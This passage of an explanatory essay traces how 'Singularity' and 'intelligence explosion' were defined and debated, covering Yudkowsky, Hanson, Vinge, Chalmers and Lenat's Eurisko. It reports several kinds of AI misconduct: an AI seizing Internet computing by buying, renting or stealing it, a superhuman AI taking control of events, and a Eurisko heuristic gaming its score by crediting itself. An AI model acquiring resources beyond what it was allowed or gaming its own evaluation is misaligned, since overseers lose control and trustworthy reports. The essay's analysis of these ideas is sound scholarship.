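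This is a substantial change from 2007. If ordinary economic growth already has a gain slightly above 1, then "more than 1.000" is too weak a condition for an explosion, because a civilisation of unenhanced scientists could meet it. The 2013 version avoids this problem by requiring a much larger gain and quick rounds, but "much greater than 1" leaves the boundary between combustion and explosion vague.

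Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also pointed out a difference between the two cases. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind, and although the loop gain is a precise concept, no one had measured its value. This difference weakens any confident forecast, including Yudkowsky's own.

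### Whether each improvement is harder than the last

In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director that year, was preparing an FAQ for its website. He asked readers to comment on his draft answer to "What is the Singularity?", which explained the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change in turn.

One reader asked how anyone knows that making a mind more intelligent doesn't become exponentially more difficult. If it does, the loop might grow slowly or stop at a low level. For example, if each improvement lets an AI work 10 per cent faster but the next one takes twice as much work, the second improvement takes about 1.8 times as long as the first, and the eleventh takes nearly 400 times as long. The AI improves itself at every step, as the core claim requires, but progress slows almost to nothing. With improvements like these, the loop speeds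 up only if each one increases the AI's working speed by a larger factor than it increases the work needed for the next.

The reader thought the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly answered the objection, but wanted the list to address it. When a different reader asked for opposing arguments in general, another participant replied that counterarguments had no place in a text that only explains terms. That rule was reasonable for the term "intelligence explosion", but it suited the draft poorly because the draft also described the machine as becoming vastly more intelligent "quickly", and the objection casts doubt on that speed.

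*What is the Singularity?* contains a partial answer, although it was not written as a reply. The Institute saw no sign that smarter brains had become progressively harder to evolve, and thought that human evolution had if anything sped up, with shorter intervals between the larger developments. This is evidence against a steep rise in difficulty from apes to humans, but it is weak evidence about the range above humans, where no examples exist.

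Computer chess seems to support the objection. In a later post, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds. Whether chess programs had diminishing returns depends on which scale matters, and chess doesn't show which one matters for intelligence in general.

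Another objection concerned the draft's starting point, a machine that surpasses humans at designing AI. One reader pointed out that people have designed computers with the help of computers for decades, and that automation gradually increases the machines' share of the work. On this view, the loop began to close long ago, and design won't pass from humans to machines on any particular day. The reader therefore expected a different growth curve, without the sudden take-off that follows in the simpler story when machines reach human level. This is a good objection to the date of an explosion but a weaker objection to the loop, which can strengthen gradually and still exceed a gain of 1.

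Muehlhauser published the finished text as the Institute's *Singularity FAQ*, where "Singularity" meant only the intelligence explosion. A reader soon pointed out that the section on dates mixed in other meanings, since Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 had little in common with what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser agreed and changed it. The later version, MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, still lists both forecasts but describes what each man predicted. It also lists Michael Nielsen's estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2100, which ranged from 0.2 per cent to about 70 per cent. The Institute had to collect opinions because nobody can work out a date from the feedback loop. With a value for k, people could judge whether the process would sustain itself once it had begun, but not when it would begin.

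The later FAQ gave brain-computer interfaces a smaller role. In the 2007 talk they had formed a loop of their own, but in the FAQ they "might hasten" an explosion by helping people solve the hard problems of AI sooner. Its discussion of whether an explosion might never occur covers philosophical objections to thinking machines, unspecified hidden obstacles, global catastrophe and totalitarian government, but not the possibility that each improvement is harder than the last.

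### From "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion"

By the time of the FAQ, Yudkowsky had turned against the word "Singularity". He wrote on his website that it had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began, and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He said the kind he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law", so he advised readers to forget the word and consider the issue. He had already complained in the 2007 essay about a fourth meaning, which he called Apocalyptism. This was the vague idea, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article, that some crazy nerds expect something huge to happen.

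His objection to Moore's law had a technical basis. Some writers assumed that the critical moment would come a few years after the first human-level AI, when better chips had made such minds two or four times as fast. The Institute replied that, instead of waiting for better chips, an AI could buy, rent or steal a large share of the computers already on the Internet, perhaps gaining hundreds or thousands of times as much power as its builders had used. At one doubling every 18 months, a hundredfold increase equals ten years of Moore's law and a thousandfold increase fifteen. An AI that obtained this in a week would immediately be far ahead of the trend. The argument is strongest if the first AI runs on a small part of the world's hardware, since a project that already used a tenth of it could grow only tenfold.

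The public did not follow these distinctions. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalled that a conversation in 2008 had gone badly because he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Singularity University, an unrelated organisation with a similar name, added to the confusion. According to the futurist website Explaining the Future, the Institute defined the Singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, while the University used the word more widely.

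The Institute's researchers changed their vocabulary before the Institute changed its name. The January 2011 abstract of *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) describes a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-comparable AI to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity. Anna Salamon worked at the Institute, and Bostrom was by then at Oxford. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists one of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts in his debate with Hanson as "Optimization and the Singularity". When the Institute published the debate as a book in 2013, the chapter was titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

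The new term was also narrower than the old definition. One superhuman mind that never improved itself would have been a Singularity according to the Institute's website, but not an intelligence explosion. Salamon and Bostrom's description leaves out enhanced humans and adds a requirement of speed. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky also excluded a general economic or technological speed-up, and remarked that people now often used "Singularity" to mean that. His example was Hanson's model, in which computer copies of human brains do the work and the economy doubles in a matter of months. The model contains no mind smarter than a human, so it does not describe an intelligence explosion.

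In December 2012, Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, the annual conference that the Institute had held since 2006. As part of the deal, the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. On 30 January 2013, it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) explained that its market research supported a general name, because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or partisan. It was also handing its rationality training to another organisation so that it could concentrate on technical research. When its new website opened on 28 February, MIRI (2013) wrote there that it was shifting its focus away from "movement-building".

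Supporters who discussed the change in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* mostly approved. One reported that people in the pub who recognised the old name answered "ah, Kurzweil!" Another said that almost every journalist had confused the Institute with the University. A third thought that the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning". *What are the differences between a singularity*, an article on the introductory AI safety site AISafety.info, also describes the term as inconsistent and says that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

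The Institute's mission statement did not change when its name did. In 2004 the Institute had described itself as devoted solely to creating the Singularity, and by 2013 its stated aim was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". The mission therefore kept the Institute's definition of the Singularity from the early 2000s, but did not use the word "Singularity" or mention a feedback loop.

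## Which cases each definition counts and which it gets wrong

Defining a bird as an animal that flies would include bats and leave out penguins. Biologists can call both results mistakes because they already agree on which animals are birds. There is no such agreement about what counts as a "Singularity", so the fairest test is whether a definition includes cases that its own users would reject or leaves out cases they care about. By this standard, Vinge was not wrong to leave out the Industrial Revolution, since he never meant to include it.

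The table applies the three definitions to nine cases, some historical and some imaginary. In the imaginary cases, nothing happens beyond what the description mentions, so the lone superhuman mind, for example, never produces a successor.

| Case | Trend | Unpredictability | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing gets cheaper for decades, but no machine reaches human level | Yes (error) | No | No |
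| One superhuman mind appears and cannot improve itself | No | Yes | No (error) |
| Researchers jump to superhuman AI by adding computing power | Not before the predicted date (error) | Yes | No (error) |
| Implant users design better implants over a century | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Enhanced humans improve themselves and follow every step | No | No (error) | Yes |
| Self-improving software stalls below human level | No | No | Yes, without a threshold (error) |
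| Nanotechnology brings abundance without greater minds | Possibly | No | No |
| Writing, printing and science improve human problem-solving | No | No | Yes, without a threshold (error) |
| Farming and industry speed up growth | No | No | Depends on what counts as intelligence |

### Riches without greater minds

Suppose chips keep getting cheaper until the 2040s, but nobody learns to write software that thinks as well as a person. Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 compares the price of computing with the capacity of human brains, so this case could still count as a singularity. Kurzweil would reject that result, because he expected human-level software long before then. He could exclude the case by also requiring such software, but the date would then depend on when programmers manage to write it, which can't be predicted from the price of computing.

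In a 1993 essay, Vinge described a similar world, except that its hardware eventually stops improving. Its computers are very powerful, and its digital devices work so smoothly that they seem analogue, but nothing ever "wakes up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that technology without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

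That phrase also fits a world in which nanotechnology, the manufacture of products atom by atom, makes goods very cheap while minds stay the same. Cheap goods don't make anyone more intelligent, so there is no feedback loop. Kurzweil's general description of technology that "irreversibly" transforms human life could cover this case, but his calculation does not.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that nanotechnology would change the economy less than people expect, because it would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 per cent of American output. Even if manufacturing took no resources, moving a tenth of the economy's resources to other work would produce only about 11 per cent more of everything else.

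### Farming, industry and breaks in the trend

Hanson used "singularity" for "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", and he thought that history already contained at least two. His evidence was how long the human economy took to double in size:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
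| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

He measured the first era by population, since it rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years. He left out fire, writing, computers and plastics because none of them changed the growth rate in this way.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted a sum of four exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbolic curve, the type used in the 1960 population paper, had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours the exponentials, because the sum of four has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three. The data are also poor. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a commenter who had built a statistical model of this kind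 doubted that "fancy math" gives more insight than verbal debate.

Hanson preferred a model with three exponentials and a number for how sharply each era gave way to the next. At 1, the old and new economies add together, and higher numbers mean sharper transitions. He got 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farmers as well as replacing them. So even the Industrial Revolution, a clear change in the growth rate, was gradual by this measure.

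The trend definition handles such breaks poorly. Someone in 1700 with perfect records of the farming era would have expected the world economy to double by about 2600. According to Hanson, it had doubled ten times in the industrial era by 2008. Kurzweil's method allows for new technologies that keep a curve going, but not for one that suddenly makes growth 60 times as fast. If that happened in 2030, his calculation could still date the singularity to 2045, after life had already changed beyond recognition.

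Hanson based a forecast on the breaks. If the next speed-up were also between 60 and 250 times, he wrote, the economy would double every week to every month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter times are closer to what his preferred model implies, because it gives the industrial economy an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. The forecast relies on two earlier transitions, and in a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) said that the pattern only "weakly suggests" another one.

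Neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky wanted to count farming and industry. In his talk *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge said that the Singularity would differ in kind from both because it would produce minds beyond ours. He thought the rise of humans was a better comparison, and possibly also the Cambrian explosion, when many new forms of animal life appeared about half a billion years ago. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky objected that farming "sets too low a standard" for the kind of innovation he had in mind.

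### Superhuman minds without a feedback loop

A single superhuman mind could transform medicine, war and politics even if nobody found a better design. Vinge's later definitions and the Singularity Institute's early one count this as a singularity. The feedback-loop definition excludes it because no further improvement follows. That exclusion is an error by the Institute's own standard, since its mission still covered any smarter-than-human intelligence.

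In a more likely case, researchers train a larger version of an existing system and find it far more capable than they expected. Vinge imagined in 1993 that researchers might be surprised in this way, and gave them the line "We were just tweaking some parameters". An intellectual runaway follows in his story, but ordinary human work produces the first superhuman mind.

According to AISafety.info, a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by humans may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement does. The site's second-hand summary of his view matters here because he did more than anyone to define the Singularity as a feedback loop. The site also describes the "sharp left turn", AI researcher Nate Soares's term for when a system's abilities quickly extend to many new fields, which need not involve self-improvement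 either.

A defender of the feedback-loop definition could reply that a superhuman AI would soon start improving itself, so the definition would still count this case, only late. But that delay is a serious fault if the AI is already powerful enough to take control of events. The reply also doesn't cover the lone mind that can't improve itself.

### Improvement that people can follow

Brain implants create the opposite problem. If the users of each generation of implants design slightly better ones for the next, the feedback-loop definition counts the process even if it takes a century. Yudkowsky used implants to explain the loop, so he could hardly reject this case entirely. But such a slow process doesn't satisfy his strong claim, in which he expected progress to move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

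Whether the unpredictability definition counts the implants depends on who is trying to understand the result. After a century, people without implants might not understand it, while people with them might find each step ordinary. Vinge considered this kind of gradual change safer than an abrupt one, because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded".

Suppose that everyone is enhanced to be far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and that people then use their new abilities to enhance themselves again, understanding every step. Nobody loses the ability to foresee the future, so Vinge's unpredictability definition excludes this case. Yet he listed human enhancement among his routes to the Singularity, so he would have called it a Singularity. In 1993 he even described humans becoming "their own successors" as one of the best outcomes people could hope for.

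He could fix this by judging unpredictability from the position of people today, who could not foresee such a world even if its inhabitants understood it perfectly. But this would bring back Szabo's objection that unpredictability is nothing new.

### Eurisko and software that stalls

Eurisko, a program designed by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, is a real example of software that improved itself and then apparently stalled. It worked with rules of thumb called heuristics, which it could also apply to the heuristics themselves, including the ones for finding new heuristics. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how this worked and what the program found in eight fields.

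In one case, a heuristic had succeeded many times, so Eurisko followed another heuristic and made the first more general by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never useful more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" by "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, became a permanent part of the program. Eurisko had slightly improved its own method of improvement.

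Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat ran simulated battles for about 1,300 hours of computing time, and after each battle Eurisko searched for rules that explained why one fleet had won. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armour.

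Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, because each morning he removed the heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He also said that most of the discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

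The program was much less successful at improving itself in general. Lenat wrote its control procedure in a form it could edit, but its edits always caused bugs. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new ones specific to the field. One heuristic earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. Lenat had to put some of the code where the program could not change it.

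Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, called Eurisko "more recursive than either humans or natural selection". But he wrote that it stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and that Lenat could not push it further. Yudkowsky made this claim 25 years after Lenat's own paper, in which Lenat was optimistic and looked forward to the next tournament.

Yudkowsky gave a simpler example of an optimising compiler, which translates a program into machine code and makes it faster. Suppose the compiler can process its own code and become 20 per cent faster, which gives it time to find more optimisations on the next run. On his simplified assumptions, the total improvement is 20 per cent after the first run, 24 per cent after the second and 24.8 per cent after the third, and it never exceeds 25 per cent. The loop gain is 0.2, since each improvement leads to another a fifth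 as large.

The compiler and Eurisko both improve themselves, so the feedback-loop definition includes them unless it sets a minimum gain. Yet nobody who uses the definition would say that Eurisko, which ran at Stanford in the early 1980s, brought about the Singularity.

### Writing, printing and science

Writing let people keep more information than they could remember, and printing spread it to more people. Both helped scientists, whose work later produced better ways to store and share information. This is a loop in intelligence if "intelligence" includes what people can do with tools and with one another, not only what a brain can do. Vinge took this wider view in 1993, when he wrote that whenever people get better at accessing and communicating information, they have "in some sense" increased their natural intelligence. On that view, the loop began with writing, about five thousand years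 ago.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that the loop involves the whole economy. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. Producing more of those requires general economic progress, to which almost all people and machines already contribute. He therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question about whether the economy can.

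Hanson made a related argument in his debate with Yudkowsky. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves especially fast because each helps improve the others. He called these episodes storms of mutual improvement and wrote that they usually run out quickly. In his view, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

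Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team should build computer tools, use them to build better ones, and repeat the process. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

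Yudkowsky answered in *Recursion, Magic* that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A computer might make someone 10 per cent better at some problems, including a few in computer design, but "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice", so the gain was below 1. If every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, the result might have been different. One reader asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when many inventions make further inventions possible. Yudkowsky told another reader that the important thing was how much of an improvement people can reinvest in further improvements.

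His answer combines two ways to exclude writing and science. The first counts only changes to the mind itself, which excludes both however powerful they become. The second requires a minimum gain, which would have to be clearly above 1 because Yudkowsky's 2013 report put the ordinary world economy's gain slightly above 1.

### Do the core claims agree and the strong claims conflict?

The three definitions select different cases, which might suggest that the theories behind them conflict. Yudkowsky claimed in 2007 that the three core claims "support each other" while the three strong claims "tend to contradict each other". His example covers only two of the three pairs of strong claims, so all three are worth checking, as are the three pairs of core claims.

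The core claims are compatible, and each gives some support to the other. If technological change feeds on itself, people should create smarter-than-human minds sooner, and those minds should then speed up technology. But neither claim implies the other, because computing could improve for decades without producing such a mind.

The core claims about greater minds and about the feedback loop are more closely connected. The claim about the loop applies only if technology improves on human intelligence. The claim about greater minds is that it soon will, so together they imply that the loop will start. A loop would also make the future stranger than a single superhuman mind would.

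Accelerating change and the feedback loop support each other least. Yudkowsky's argument for the loop starts from the premise that intelligence has always been the source of technology. *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009) accepts accelerating change but rejects this premise, because most science and engineering depends on experiments and tinkering. If this objection is right, past acceleration is evidence that better tools speed up progress, but it gives much less reason to think that better minds alone would.

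Among the strong claims, the clearest conflict is between smooth curves and an explosion. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky made fun of the idea that computing would still double every 18 months after the arrival of minds that think a million times faster than people. Chips would improve a hundredfold in ten years, but the minds would have had the equivalent of ten million years to think. A curve based on the work of human engineers should not hold once they are no longer doing the work. But the conflict depends on the shape of the curve. Someone who expected hyperbolic growth could believe in both a smooth curve and an explosion, at least until the formula approached infinity.

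Forecasting from smooth curves conflicts with absolute unpredictability only when the forecast covers the period after superhuman minds arrive. Yudkowsky's example was using Moore's law to forecast 2099, which would require guessing what those minds will do. But a forecaster could use a curve to predict when the first one will arrive and predict nothing after that. Vinge did almost exactly this in 1993, when he based his dates for their arrival largely on hardware progress.

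Absolute unpredictability conflicts with an explosion, though Yudkowsky didn't explain how. The strong version of the explosion is a prediction that superhuman minds will improve themselves until they are vastly more powerful than people. If their behaviour is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that they will try. Good had already considered a selfish machine that might not want to design its replacement.

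The conflict disappears if only the methods are unpredictable, like the moves of a stronger chess player. Yudkowsky took this position in *Recursion, Magic*, arguing that almost any goal gives a mind a reason to improve its abilities, and that people should expect to be surprised by how a smarter mind does it. His claim that the strong versions "tend to" contradict each other is therefore correct as worded, but weakening one of them is usually enough to remove the contradiction.

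### What a threshold would have to specify

The feedback-loop definition needs a threshold to exclude compilers, Eurisko and the history of science. A single number would not be enough, because these cases fall short in different ways. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) requires any version of the hypothesis to name the quantity that grows and to claim that its growth accelerates and that this leads to a discontinuity in human history. Anyone setting a threshold for the feedback loop would have to specify the gain, the speed and the level that intelligence reaches.

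A definition based on the gain needs a standard for what counts as an improvement of similar size and a minimum time that the gain must stay above 1. Otherwise, a program that found a few easy improvements in its first hour and then stopped would qualify. Eurisko might have qualified this way if Lenat had measured only its best day.

Takeoff speed can be defined by the growth of the whole economy. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a faster takeoff, no such four-year doubling would come first. By the same four-to-one ratio, the last step towards modern growth was slow. In Hanson's model with four exponentials, an economy that doubled every 58 years came between farming and the present economy, which doubles about every 15 years.

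World output could rise late if an AI improves itself inside one laboratory, so a definition based on the speed of the loop would have to measure the time between improvements instead. Thorstad notes that Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Improvement through brain implants over a century would be too slow for either category.

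Most advocates that Thorstad discusses expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum level at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Loosemore and Goertzel's figure means little without a unit of intelligence. Chalmers's comparison needs no unit, but nobody can say exactly when a machine has met it.

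The level and the speed also depend on each other. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take only 20. A definition that required the level but not the speed would count both cases as singularities.

| Threshold | Example of a requirement | Cases it would exclude |
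|---|---|---|
| Gain | More than one further improvement of similar size, all the way to superhuman intelligence | The compiler and Eurisko |
| Speed | From human level to far beyond it within a few years | A century of implants |
| Level | Minds far beyond the best human minds | Eurisko, writing, science, farming and industry |

Even with all three requirements, the definition would leave out the lone superhuman mind and the sudden jump from more computing power, because adding requirements can only remove cases. To include them, people using the definition would have to count greater-than-human minds however they arise, as the Singularity Institute originally did.

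## When does a feedback loop accelerate? Arguments from 2008 to 2013

Eurisko had a feedback loop and still stalled, so a feedback loop doesn't necessarily accelerate. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky used the blog they shared to debate what determines whether one does. Both accepted that machines could help improve machines, but they disagreed about how much faster progress would become and whether one project could keep the gains to itself.

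### Changing the process that does the improving

Yudkowsky used the term "optimisation process" for a process that finds the rare arrangements that meet some goal among the vast number that don't. In his example, jumbling the atoms of a car at random would almost certainly produce something that couldn't travel. Natural selection and human intelligence are both optimisation processes.

Yudkowsky distinguished between the things a process improves (the object level) and the process itself (the meta level). Evolution produced cats, but cats haven't changed how evolution works. Scientific discoveries have likewise left the human brain as it was. Occasionally, a product does change the process, as when evolution produced sexual reproduction, which gave natural selection new combinations of genes to work on. He thought that progress had sped up after each of these rare changes. An AI that could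 rewrite all of its own code would be able to make such changes continually.

To illustrate the effect, he described a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially.

The outcome depends on how much a given amount of effort produces. If a process's output starts to supply the effort that drives it, the general growth equation applies, with I as the total effort so far. The wheelbarrow is the case p = 1. Doubling times shrink only if p is above 1, meaning that output rises more than proportionally with total effort. Economists later expressed this condition using a number, the returns to research (r).

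Yudkowsky instead wrote that the curve for a self-improving AI would be either flat or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI was above "a certain threshold". He compared a weak AI to a chimpanzee trying to rewrite its own brain, but didn't say where the threshold was.

Hanson called Yudkowsky's view "meta-level determinism" and tested it against the past. He reasoned that if changes to the process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. One account of the fossil record lists five dramatic events between 3.8 billion and 600 million years ago, and Hanson thought perhaps two of them were changes of this kind. He also found it implausible that writing had caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

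Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't thought of deriving such predictions, partly because better designs don't always produce growth. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20 per cent better but burns 10 per cent more energy. If the supply of rabbits is limited, the new wolves can end up with a smaller population. The example is sound, but it makes his theory harder to check against history. Hanson asked why anyone should worry about a future change at the meta level if such changes hadn't caused past speed-ups.

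### One project or the whole economy

Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools. It would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario required something similar. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description, in which a small team and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and find one big innovation in the AI's software architecture.

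Hanson doubted this because he thought most of the small insights that tools need come from outside any one team, which was also his explanation for Engelbart's failure. Suppose a project makes 1 per cent of the improvements it uses and gets the rest from elsewhere. If it doubles its own rate of invention, its overall progress speeds up by only 1 per cent. A feedback loop can therefore be very weak inside a single company even if it is strong in the economy as a whole.

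The best argument on Yudkowsky's side, which Hanson summarised, is that a faster-growing system will eventually overtake a slower one, however small it is at the start. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a project with one ten-millionth of the world's capability would overtake the rest of the world in about 23 weeks if it doubled its capability every week. If it doubled every year, it would need about 25 years, which would give competitors plenty of time to copy its methods or hire its staff.

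Hanson and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on what decides between these cases. On Hanson's list of factors, leaked information, shared standards and a need for outside suppliers keep competitors close together. The leader can pull away if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if the first to reach a valuable resource can seize it easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this, and he didn't see why AIs should build on earlier successes any better than human teams with tools.

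In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) restated his case using the economic record. Over the last few million years, many dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone, but overall growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so he thought it unlikely to cause another jump unless growth economics gave a special reason to expect one. This is a good argument for starting with a low probability, though Hanson called the evidence weak. If there were 60 factors, for example, three jumps would be one for every 20 factors, which is frequent enough that the next factor should still be taken seriously.

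The feedback-loop definition lacks a threshold, and the debate about where the loop runs doesn't provide one. A loop that runs through the whole world economy could have a gain above 1, while a loop inside one laboratory could die out. The loop's location mainly affects who controls the results and how much warning everyone else gets.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument as a list of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was his term for the machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

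1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also depends on nothing stopping people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban could stop them, or a machine might not want a successor. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

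The step from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, meaning a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at sex. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point more detail only makes the copy more accurate. Chalmers thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. The step to AI+ doesn't need a feedback loop, because human engineers could make all the improvements.

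The loop appears in the step from AI+ to AI++, which depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as people (1.1^49 is about 107).

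Chalmers also described how this could fail. A 10 per cent increase might lead to an increase of only 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the human level.

The limit can still be high, as with a loop gain just below 1. If each gain is 98 per cent of the one before, intelligence levels off at about 130 times the human level. So AI++ could arrive even if the proportionality thesis is false, provided the gains shrink slowly enough.

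The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) raised this problem as an objection in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, pointed out that he had defined each new machine in the series as better than its creator by at least a fixed amount. This definition keeps the argument valid but doesn't make its conclusion any more likely. It is still uncertain whether the next machine in the series will ever exist, which depends on the proportionality thesis.

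Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He considered the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. But the thesis is about designing minds, and Turing's computers were far less intelligent than Turing. The comparison shows that a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in results, but not that a designer can create a mind better than their own.

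A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. As Chalmers noted, a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. AI design may not have these limits, but showing this requires evidence about AI, because Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases.

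Chalmers came closer than the other writers of these years to a complete threshold. He required a minimum gain in every generation, set the level at AI++ and allowed decades for the last step. In a commentary on his article, Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because other sources of growth would lead to AI++ anyway. IQ scores, for example, had been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that 300 years at this rate would add only 90 points, so the time limit excludes such slow growth.

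Chalmers also showed how to state the argument without a measure of intelligence. It needs only an ability that grows at least proportionally each time a system builds its successor, and a connection between that ability and others that people care about. For example, the growing ability could be programming, and scientific reasoning could be one of the others. This makes the claim easier to test, because people can measure programming ability. But if systems that program better are no better at science, an explosion in programming ability would matter much less. The proportionality thesis remained the least examined part of the argument, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

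### Faster minds and smarter minds

Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as separate properties and noted that either could explode without the other. In another of the commentaries, *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) asked who would notice an explosion, and imagined a computer that simulates a whole world with intelligent inhabitants.

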